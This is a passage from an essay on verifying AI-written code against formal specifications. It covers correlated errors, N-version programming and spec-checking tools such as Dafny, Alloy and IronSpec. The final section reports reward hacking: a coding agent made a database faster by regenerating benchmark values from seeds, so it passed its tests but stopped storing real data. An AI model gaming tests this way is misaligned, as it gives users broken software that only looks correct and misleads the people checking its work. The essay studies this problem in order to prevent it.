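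The same project included stronger specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. On more than 1.7 million random programs, its results matched those of the usual version of Python 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all in known edge cases.

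### Bugs without a general-purpose oracle

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examined errors that such proofs can miss. It defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a piece of software should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same voucher twice. The code doesn't crash, and it would be correct for a shop that allows repeated use.

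A crash is a failure in almost any program, so one tool can look for crashes in all of them. No general check like this exists for logic bugs, because each program has its own rules. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best. This suggests that models can often work out a program's implicit rules without an elaborate system around them. But a model can still guess a rule wrongly, as the agent did with Easter, or copy a mistake from faulty code.

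### How much intent such properties capture

Lorica gives the example of a payment system in which money must not disappear during a transfer. One line can express this:

```python
assert sum(balances_after) == sum(balances_before)
```

The same line works for refunds, fees and any other operation that moves money between accounts within the system. It doesn't get longer as the program grows from three such operations to three hundred. A partial specification saves the most writing in cases like this, which contradict the claim that a specification must be as long as the code.

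But the one-line property also allows transfers that go to the wrong person or never happen. A specification could exclude these by requiring that the sender's balance fall by the right amount, the recipient's rise by the same amount and every other balance stay the same. That specifies the balances completely, but for a simple transfer it takes about as much writing as the code, because it includes everything specific to transfers that the shorter property left out.

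Such properties can be valuable even when they describe only a small share of a program's behaviour. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, and Google reported a similar share of the serious security bugs in its Chromium browser in 2020. A specification that only ruled out memory errors would leave out almost everything about how a browser should work, but meeting it would prevent most of the serious security flaws in programs like these.

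Properties that everyone wants are also easy to validate, because there is little need to ask the user about them. For the same reason, we can't learn from them what a particular user wants. Proving that neither of the two functions for removing duplicates crashes would be useful, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the one that returns [1,2,3,4] and the one that returns [1,3,4].

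## When specification and code share one misunderstanding

A specification that does choose between the two functions can choose the wrong one. Suppose the user wanted [1,3,4], but a language model takes the request to mean keeping one copy of every number. It writes the function that returns [1,2,3,4], and then this postcondition:

```python
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
assert set(result) == set(items)
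```

The first line forbids repeats, and the second requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The function meets both conditions for every list of integers, so a proof would succeed and make the misreading harder to notice.

If the model had misread the request in only the code or only the postcondition, the two would have conflicted. The postcondition that requires [1,3,4] rejects [1,2,3,4], and the one above rejects [1,3,4] because the 2 is missing. Verification misses a mistake in the code only if the specification allows what the faulty code does, either because the specification is too weak, like the nearly empty ones in *Verified but Vacuous*, or because it contains the same mistake.

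If mistakes in the specification and the code were independent, checking one against the other would catch most of them. If each were wrong in 5% of cases, both would be wrong in only 0.25%. In the 1980s, software engineers began studying how far short of this real programs fall, though they were comparing programs with other programs.

### Why separate authors fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method was meant for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactors, and its expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

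Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work doesn't guarantee this. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ be the share of them whose version fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. If we pick two authors at random, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance is

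E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance, which measures how much θ varies between inputs. Independence would give just (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and the two figures match only if every input is equally hard.

In each row of this table, a single version fails on 5% of cases.

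| Where the failures are | Two versions fail together |
|---|---|
| 5% of versions fail on every case | 0.0025 |
| Half of versions fail on a tenth of cases, none elsewhere | 0.025 |
| All versions fail on a twentieth of cases, none elsewhere | 0.05 |

In the middle row, the probability that both versions fail is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times the figure for independence. If one version has failed, the case must be a hard one, so the chance that the other has failed too rises from 5% to 50%. A second version still catches half of the failures in this row, but none in the bottom row. The Ansible request that all six models misread came close to the bottom-row case.

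The same reasoning applies to a specification and a program written from one request, if we count a specification as failing on a case when it permits a wrong output or forbids a right one. But two programs can fail on the same case in different ways. If the right answer is 7 and they return 8 and 9, comparing them reveals a problem. Similarly, a wrong specification will often reject a program that is wrong in some other way. If the hard cases in the middle row each had five equally likely wrong answers, two programs would give the same wrong answer on 0.5% of cases instead of 2.5%. But when the only possible answers are yes and no, two programs that fail on the same case always give the same wrong answer.

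Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. Each method, A and B, has its own θ, and the chance of joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each method fails half the time on a tenth of cases and never on the rest. If both have the same hard cases, they fail together on 2.5% of all cases. If half of the hard cases overlap, they fail together on 1.25%, and if none overlap, they never fail together.

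Writing a postcondition is a different method from writing a program, and the difference protects against slips in carrying out the task much better than against misunderstandings of the task. A programmer writing a sort can stop a loop one step too early, but a two-line postcondition for sorting has no loop in which to repeat that mistake. Someone who never thinks about empty lists, however, will overlook them in both the program and the postcondition.

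### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a small anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it among themselves. The program read radar points, evaluated 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its 241 output values on each test with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

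Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One of the shared faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them to debug. Someone with the same gap in knowledge could easily forget the same case when writing a formal specification.

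Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that the task was small and that the testing was inadequate. In their own study of six programs, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that independence should be tested by checking whether programs fail on the same inputs, not by counting identical faults. Their programs had often failed on the same inputs because of faults that seemed unrelated. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of their critics, had also rejected independence. They were clearly right on this point. They had concluded only that calculations based on independence could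 overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique doesn't work.

Another objection matters more for specifications. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a system of several versions gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce a result has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but if a specification and a program disagree during development, somebody can find out why before anyone depends on either.

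AI agents have made the experiment much easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

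The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agents.

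Majority voting among three programs still reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. But the remaining trios averaged about 416 failures each, close to the worst trio's 419. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes that individual programs made, but not the ones they shared.

### Errors that language models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, so we should expect them to share misunderstandings. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers per question, they did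 so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by asking another good model.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because people and models both pick some wrong answers more often than others. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate the agreement, especially among accurate models, since two models that were both right would count as making the same mistake. These two problems probably don't explain the whole effect, but they make its size uncertain.

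*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who resolved every disagreement correctly would have been wrong on at most 1.6%. This is a good reason to use a second description to find disagreements, but not to settle them by vote.

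Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems, the number left after excluding those that nearly all or hardly any programs solved. They kept only the programs that passed three basic tests. Taking the majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Failures were even more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, made almost no difference.

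### One model writing both code and tests

A coding agent often writes a program and then its tests in a single session, with the program in view. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests. They had five models write Python programs for three benchmarks, kept faulty ones, and asked the same models for tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

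The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty program, in the same conversation, and about 25% when it started fresh and saw only the task description. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to trigger. The difference between them is more informative, and it appeared in all five models.

Tests based on both the task description and the code detected only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone, so the models apparently made little use of the description. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap. On one benchmark, even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions did better than tests written with the code in view.

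The tests that followed the code weren't noticeably smaller, and they exercised about as many lines. They also often ran the faulty program on inputs it handled wrongly, so they probably missed the fault because they gave the wrong output as the expected one. In a Java example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a faulty program used the wrong method to compare two pieces of text, and the model treated the result as intended and wrote a test that required it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only about 3% of tests written from faulty code exposed the fault.

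Formal specifications are open to the same influence, since models also copy errors from faulty code into them.

### The cart policy

Two descriptions can also agree because both are out of date. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, describes working on a cart policy with IBM's coding assistant, Bob. He changed a period in the design from 30 to 90 days, but the code and tests still used 30 days, so the tests all passed. Every requirement's ID was still linked correctly, because the links recorded only which parts belonged together, not whether they matched.

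Nobody had misunderstood the policy, and the tests were correct when written. A proof would not have caught the mistake either if its contract had still specified 30. One remedy is to have the code and the tests read the number from a single file, so that a change reaches both, but a typo there would also affect both. Sharing a source keeps the code and tests consistent but makes them less independent, so someone still needs to check the number against the policy.

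### Keeping the descriptions apart

The best-supported remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the specification. Konstantinou and colleagues measured the effect of hiding the code on tests, and the gain from 14% to 25% is large for a change that takes almost no effort. Writing the specification before the code has the same effect, because there is no code to copy. The experiment can't show whether the order itself matters, since the tests in the better condition came from a fresh conversation that contained no code.

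Writing the specification first may also help by making people think about the requirement. *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software*, a blog post from September 2026, describes a password-reset feature that a coding agent built in about five minutes. The reset link still worked after the user had set a new password. The request hadn't mentioned this, but the blogger had written a behavioural test beforehand that required the link to stop working. The test failed, and the agent fixed the problem. The blogger believes the agent's own tests would have missed it, which is plausible, but didn't check. This is also a single case, from a post that features a commercial testing tool.

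Hiding the code can't help if the model misreads the request the same way twice. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that having a different model write the specification would help somewhat. Votes among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independence would give, compared with 44% for programs from a mix of models. But the single-model trios were slightly more reliable overall, at 0.92 compared with 0.90, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests.

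A weak model is less of a problem as a specification writer than as a voter, because its mistakes mostly cause false alarms that someone can investigate. The danger is a model that makes the same mistake as the code. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company as the grader. None of these experiments measured how many more faults a formal specification catches when different models write the specification and the code, so the evidence for this remedy is indirect.

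The company StrongDM hides its test scenarios from the agents that write its code, which mainly stops them from tailoring their programs to the tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that AI also judges the results, so it may still share blind spots with the agents that wrote the code.

A person can bring in knowledge that no model has. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for developing programs with proofs, an agent asks the team questions and records the answers in a document. The agent proves code against a formal specification in Verus only after two people have approved that document. GitHub Next argues that this avoids "vibe verification", its name for proofs of nearly empty specifications that models wrote themselves. The argument is sensible, but GitHub Next offers no data to support it.

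Several specifications from one person are a weaker safeguard. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person, and call their independence "syntactic only". In another experiment, researchers mathematically compared two independent formal specifications before anyone wrote the program, which let them repair faults that would otherwise have reached every version.

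*Clover* (2023) automates comparisons of this kind. It takes a program, its formal contract and its docstring (a short English description), and checks that each pair agrees. The verifier Dafny checks that the code meets the contract. For the other comparisons, a language model reconstructs one part from another. For instance, the model writes new code from the contract alone, and Clover runs the old and new code on sample inputs to see whether the results match. The model also writes a new docstring from the contract and judges whether it means the same as the original.

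These reconstructions can expose a contract that is too weak. If a sorting contract requires only that the output be in order, a model working from the contract alone might write a program that returns an empty list, and the sample inputs would show the difference. But the model might also guess that the contract is about sorting and write a correct program, which would hide the omission. Clover's developers have tested this remedy with GPT-4 and Dafny, but it checks consistency, so if one model has written all three parts from the same misreading, they will agree.

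The docstring is the most promising source of outside information, because it can be the user's own words. In the duplicates example, those words are "remove duplicates". A model that reconstructs a contract from them will probably choose the common reading, which gives [1,2,3,4]. It would then flag as wrong a contract written for [1,3,4], the result this user wanted, and approve one written for [1,2,3,4].

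## Checking the specification itself

A user who can't read a formal contract can still look at the outputs it permits. Someone who wanted [1,3,4] would object on seeing that a contract accepts [1,2,3,4], even if the same model had written both the contract and the code. Several kinds of tool can produce such evidence, often before anyone has written a program. The tools find different faults, and a two-line specification can show most of the differences.

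### The common-elements specification

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examines a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two arrays have in common. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
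```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur in both arrays, and the second forbids repeats. Dafny proved that GPT-4's program meets both. The researchers who built the dataset then reviewed the specification by hand and labelled it strong. But the specification doesn't require the result to include every common number, so a function that always returns an empty list would also pass. Changing the first `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("if and only if") fixes this.

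| Output for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | accepts | accepts |
| [5,4] | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,4,5] | rejects | rejects |

### Running the specification

The most direct check is to run the specification as if it were a program. The user supplies an input, and the computer returns the outputs that the specification permits. A specification doesn't include a method for finding an output, so the computer may have to generate candidates and test each one. For the two arrays in the table, it could try every list that can be made from the six different numbers without repeats. There are 1,957 such lists, and five of them meet the original specification: [], [4], [5], [4,5] and [5,4]. Only the last two meet the corrected one.

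Anyone who looked at the five would see that a condition was missing. A contradictory specification would be just as obvious, because no output would pass. But this search soon becomes impractical, because with 20 different numbers there are more than six quintillion lists to try.

### Whether specifications should be executable

Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in 1989 against requiring specifications to be executable. They held that a specification language can express more if it allows conditions that no machine can evaluate in general, such as statements about every integer. Writers who must make a specification executable also tend to describe one way of computing the answer, and programmers may copy it even when another would be better.

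The common-elements task illustrates this worry. A natural executable version is the Python expression `[x for x in a if x in b]`. For the arrays in the table it returns [4,5] and never [5,4], so a programmer can't tell from it whether the order matters. It also repeats any common number that occurs twice in the first array, which its writer may not have intended.

Norbert Fuchs replied in 1992 that checking a specification against what users want is extremely difficult, and that users need to see how the program will behave. He rewrote Hayes and Jones's examples in a logic-based language, where the writer states conditions and the computer searches for values that satisfy them. The new versions ran, and he argued that they were almost as abstract as the originals. The search through 1,957 lists works the same way, and it does not specify the order.

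Much of the disagreement goes away if the computer only has to check a proposed output, which is usually far quicker than finding one. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,006 programming-competition problems, each with a specification in Verus. Its tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects a given output, and it could convert 854 of the postconditions (85%). Most short specifications are therefore executable in this limited sense, as Fuchs would have expected. But the failure rate rose from 5% on easy LeetCode problems to 18% on hard ones, because harder problems tend to need more expressive conditions, which was Hayes and Jones's point.

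Even the correction to the common-elements specification makes it slightly harder to run. The original first line covers only the numbers in the result, so a program can check them one by one. The corrected line covers every integer, since any integer might be in both arrays and missing from the result. A person can see that it's enough to check the numbers in the two arrays and the result, but a tool has to infer this.

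Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues ran into the same limit in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). They restated the specifications of 1,007 VeriContest problems for their own verifier and ran the new versions on the benchmark's tests, which validated 658. Another 134 contained a quantifier (a "for all" or "there exists") whose cases the check couldn't list, and for 169 the tests didn't finish. AI agents reviewed the specifications that the tests couldn't settle, though only a sample in some groups, and found none that was wrong.

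### Stepping through states

A program that keeps running, such as a booking system, has no single output to inspect. Animation tools such as ProB, which was developed for the specification language B, let a person step through the program's states before it is written. Given a specification of the possible states and steps, ProB displays the current state and every step allowed next. The user picks a step and sees the new state.

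The common-elements function has only one step, but it could be part of a small service where people add numbers to two lists and ask which numbers are in both. A user might start with empty lists, add 4 to each, and then ask. With the original specification, ProB would show two possible answers, [4] and [], and the user would see that [] is wrong.

Animation can also reveal that a specification is too strong, because a step the user expects will be missing from the menu. But animation covers only the paths that somebody chooses to follow.

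### Small instances and counterexamples

Alloy, a specification language and tool that Daniel Jackson designed, searches every case up to a size limit set by the user and returns examples that satisfy the specification. If the limit allows only two different numbers and the lists are treated as sets, the original common-elements specification permits 25 combinations of two inputs and a result. In nine of them, a common number is missing from the result. Someone who looked at three of the 25 at random would see at least one of those nine about three times out of four.

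The user can also state a claim and ask Alloy for a counterexample. If the claim is that every number that appears in both inputs is in the result, the smallest counterexample has the same single number in each input and an empty result. But anyone who thinks of this claim has already thought of the missing condition, so browsing examples is more useful for finding conditions nobody has thought of.

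Model checkers do the same for sequences of steps. TLC, the best-known one for TLA+, explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. If a state breaks a stated rule, TLC reports the steps that led to it. In the service with two lists, it would report adding 4 to the first list, adding 4 to the second, asking, and getting an empty answer. A search limited to lists of three numbers can't find a fault that needs four, so both tools rely on most faults showing up in small cases.

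### Correct and altered outputs

If the user has a few examples of correct behaviour, a tool can test the specification on them. For each input, Lahiri's 2024 method replaces the body of the program with a single assignment of the correct output, such as `result := [4, 5]`, and uses Dafny to try to prove that the specification holds. A failure suggests that the specification is too strong. The method then alters the output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping an element or inserting a random one, and checks whether the proof now fails. The share of altered outputs that the specification rejects is its completeness score.

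The common-elements specification rejected [6] but accepted [4] and [5], and scored 0.6. Lahiri checked 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications in this way and found at least two more that were weaker than their "strong" label implied. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference be larger than the result, so it would accept 1,000 as the answer for [1,5].

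A failed proof doesn't always mean that the specification rejects the output, because the verifier may have missed a proof that exists. Lahiri considers this unlikely when the same proof has just succeeded with a different value. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stricter procedure. The tester first tries to prove that the specification rejects a wrong output. If that fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts it. A successful second proof confirms the fault, as it would for the empty list here.

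*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin et al., 2026) uses property-based testing in place of proof. The tool checks that a Lean specification accepts each test's input and expected output, then generates other outputs, some at random and some by altering the expected one, to see whether the specification accepts any of them. In one example, a function should return true if an array is a rotated sorted array. Like the common-elements specification, the draft specification stated only a one-way implication, that if the result is true, the array has this property. For the array [1,2,3], the tool found that the specification also accepted false.

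Testing was also much faster than proof. It found 13 faulty entries in the Lean benchmark VERINA in 9 minutes, whereas proving equivalence with an AI prover took about 8 hours. Proofs have since become much cheaper. Serbanuta and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed to verify the VeriContest programs, at a median cost of $1.20 each. A proof about one concrete case is usually easier than a proof about a whole program, so tools may soon be able to use proof routinely where random testing struggles.

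Testing a specification on generated outputs works best when each input has exactly one correct output. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that altering one valid output can produce another, so the test can mark a good specification as faulty for accepting it. For example, the corrected common-elements specification rightly accepts both [4,5] and [5,4], but a tool that expected only [4,5] would report a fault.

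### How many faults the tests find

Feng and colleagues used testing to flag 18 of the 161 entries in the Lean benchmark CLEVER. Sixteen had postconditions that were too weak, one had a bug in its reference program, and one was only a possible error. A later audit found 80 faulty specifications in the benchmark, including 17 that the fault made weaker. Since 17 is close to 16, testing may have caught most faults of this kind while missing most of the others.

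A test can catch a specification that is too strong or describes the wrong task only if, on that test's input, the specification requires something different from what the user wants. Someone who confuses the median with the midpoint between the smallest and largest values will still get the correct answer, 2, for [1,2,3]. A specification that no program can meet for an empty list will pass if no test uses one.

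Post2Exe used many more cases. For each problem, Xie and colleagues asked a language model for five subtly broken versions of the correct program, made further small changes to the code automatically, and collected the wrong outputs. They also altered correct outputs directly, bringing the median to 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. These exposed 60 incomplete postconditions among the 854 that Post2Exe could run. One of the 60, for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted the output [−9,−8], even though the only negative value allowed is −1, which means that the number is absent.

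Human experts had reviewed all of these specifications, and each came with a program that an online judge had accepted and a proof that the program met the specification. Two experts also reviewed each of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert, and found 13 more that were incomplete. In 10 of these cases, the experts disagreed at first, so one of them had accepted an incomplete postcondition. One such postcondition was for a puzzle about making burgers from given numbers of tomato slices and cheese slices. It required any answer the function returned to match the given numbers, but it didn't require an answer when one existed, so an empty result always passed. The reviewers replaced the one-way implication with a two-way one.

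Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of the 1,006 specifications in total. Nobody knows how many faults remain, because a specification passes Post2Exe if it rejects every wrong output that a person or program happened to produce.

### Mutation

Programmers have long tested their tests by introducing small faults, called mutations, into a program to see whether any test fails. The same idea works on specifications if a program and a proof already exist. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutates the program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak to detect the change.

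This exposes the fault in the common-elements specification. The program goes through the first array and uses an `if` block to add each common number to the result. With the block deleted, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it.

The difficulty is that many mutations don't change what a program does. MutDafny made 118,458 mutations to 794 Dafny programs, and 30,459 of the altered programs still passed verification. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. Of the 284, 157 behaved exactly like the original, 77 pointed to weak specifications, and 50 were inconclusive. The 77 came from five specifications, including the common-elements one. Another required a search tree's insert method to return a valid tree, but didn't require that tree to contain the new value.

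Goldweber and colleagues' IronSpec mutates the specification instead. It makes small changes to the specification, discards those that weaken it or leave its meaning unchanged, and checks whether the existing proof still works with each of the others. If the program also meets a stronger specification, the original permits behaviour that the program never shows. Somebody then has to decide whether that freedom is deliberate. For example, a program that always returns the common elements in the order of the first array would meet a specification that demanded this order, but the user might not care about the order.

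IronSpec would probably miss the fault in the common-elements specification, even if it tried changing `==>` to `<==>`. GPT-4's program does return every common number, but Amaral and colleagues note that proving this requires an extra loop invariant, a statement that stays true after each pass through the loop. The old proof lacks that invariant, so it would fail with the stronger specification and IronSpec would discard the change. They also report that IronSpec's mutations revealed two faults across the 14 specifications in its evaluation.

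Neither kind of mutation is likely to help when the program and the specification share a misunderstanding. For example, a user might want to remove every number that appears more than once, while both the program and the specification keep one copy of each. A mutated program will usually still fail verification, which makes the specification look strong.

### Vacuity and missing connections

Vacuity checks look for conditions that hold only because they have nothing to apply to. The simplest check tries to derive a contradiction from the precondition alone, which is possible only if no input satisfies the precondition. This check would have caught the SP1 theorem that assumed the same number was both 0 and 1.

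Another check replaces part of a condition with "false" and tests whether the program still meets it. In the common-elements specification, the first line would become "if x is in the result, then false", which is true only when the result is empty. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, and the tool would warn that it had met the condition vacuously. But GPT-4's program usually returns something, so it would fail the altered condition and the check would report no problem. This check can reveal that a particular program exploits a weak condition, but it may miss the weakness when the program behaves as intended.

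Goldweber and colleagues cite a case in which a vacuous condition caused trouble in practice. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that a verified blockchain contract allowed double spending. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so the proof would have passed even with a faulty program, and people who inspected the specification had missed this.

Vacuity can also make results misleading on benchmarks that accept a model's specification if it is provably equivalent to a reference. Sosso and colleagues point out that any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent, no matter how different their intended tasks are.

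IronSpec includes an even simpler check, which uses only the specification's text and needs no verifier. It raises a serious warning if the postconditions don't mention the input or don't constrain the output, and milder warnings if they cover only part of either. A sorting specification that requires only an ordered output would trigger the serious warning, because it doesn't mention the input. The common-elements specification wouldn't trigger any, because it mentions both arrays and the result.

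This crude check led to five of the ten specification bugs that Goldweber and colleagues found in six real verified systems. Two were in a library that Amazon Web Services uses as a reference for encrypting data. The specification of its main encryption method would have accepted a program that returned a single zero byte whatever the input. The real code appeared to be correct in all five cases, so the immediate harm was probably small. But the proofs would not have prevented a later change from breaking the code.

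### Who judges the examples

Most of these methods end with a person deciding whether a case is right, so a sceptic can say that the problem has only moved again. If a specification needs examples to check it, the examples need checking too, and only the user knows what the user wants. *Testing Specifications In Dafny*, a workshop paper that introduced IronSpec, acknowledges this difficulty with the question "who watches the watchers?" In the full paper, Goldweber and colleagues accept that human intuition is always the final oracle.

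The usual reply is that judging a concrete case is easier than writing a general rule. Anyone can see that [] is the wrong answer for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], without knowing what `<==>` means. The experts who labelled the specification strong had to notice what a formula left out, which is much harder. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list the need for abstract reasoning as one reason people struggle to write properties for property-based testing. A single bad case also shows that a rule is wrong, so the user doesn't have to check every case.

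Tools can make the user's job easier still by choosing which cases to show. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree. When a user asks for the shared elements of two lists, it shows [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the answer [2,2]. A user who rejects that answer has established that the result shouldn't contain repeats. In a small study, developers using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often as those without it.

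Examples don't reduce the number of decisions, however. A user with n independent choices to settle may still have to give n yes-or-no answers.

The reply fails for cases that nobody thinks to show. Neither [3,4,5,6] nor [5,7,4,10] repeats a number, so a user who approves [4,5] as the result hasn't said whether a number that occurs twice in both arrays should appear once or twice. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem with specifications that their own system wrote for 188 VERINA tasks. Seven faulty ones got past a language model acting as a judge, and testing caught only two. Three of the other five excluded correct outputs in some edge cases. The same system had written the test cases, which included none of those edge cases.

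It also fails when users misjudge the cases they see. A concrete case is easy to judge only if the person can work out the right answer, and comparing two lists of 1,000 numbers by eye is harder than writing the code. This is a good reason to show small cases, but people make mistakes with those too. The researchers who labelled the common-elements specification had copied the tests for their dataset from an earlier one, and in one test they wrote that the cube of 5 is 25. Lahiri's method exposed the error because the specification was right and rejected 25. A specification with the same mistake would have agreed with the test. A wrong answer from a user can do more harm than no answer, because a tool such as TiCoder will use it to discard correct programs.

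## When the program writer exploits gaps in the specification

Even after such checks, a specification will usually permit some programs that the user would reject. This often does little harm, because programmers rarely write such programs on purpose. Hillel Wayne's definition of a sufficient specification in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* considers only "reasonable" programs, which a footnote explains are good-faith attempts. A program that converts miles to kilometres and also mines cryptocurrency would satisfy a request for a converter, but nobody acting in good faith would write it.

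Partial specifications depend heavily on the program writer trying to do what the user wants. A programmer asked to sort a list would hardly ever write a function that always returns an empty one, so a specification that checks only that the output is in order might never cause trouble. But suppose a machine tries thousands of programs and keeps the fastest one that passes. Returning an empty list passes and is faster than any real sort, so the machine will keep that program if it ever tries it.

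A good-faith programmer aims for U, the set of programs the user would be happy with, and misses only by mistake. An optimizer searches all of S, the set of programs the specification permits, for the highest score. The top-scoring programs are often outside U because they skip work the user wanted done. Researchers call choosing such programs reward hacking, and it requires no intent to deceive.

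### The database that didn't store its data

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retold a story from a conference talk by the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent had made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. A week later Lorica wrote that the agent had abandoned the requirement to store data. But according to the original account, by Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, nobody had written that requirement down.

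The Berkeley team used AI agents to write key-value stores, databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents revised the program over many rounds, and each version had to pass correctness tests before its speed counted. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed rose about sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark computed every test value from its key and a small seed, so the program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on request. This let all the data fit in memory. The program returned the right values in the benchmark but would have returned nonsense to anyone who stored a real document.

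Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, blame two gaps: the requirements didn't state that the database must keep whatever values users supply, and the tests used predictable values that real users wouldn't. The first claim is doubtful, because the sample requirements in the original paper include the rule that a read must return the last value written. The faster program breaks that rule for any value the benchmark's formula wouldn't produce, so an attempt to prove the rule for all values would have failed. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on tests than against partial specifications.

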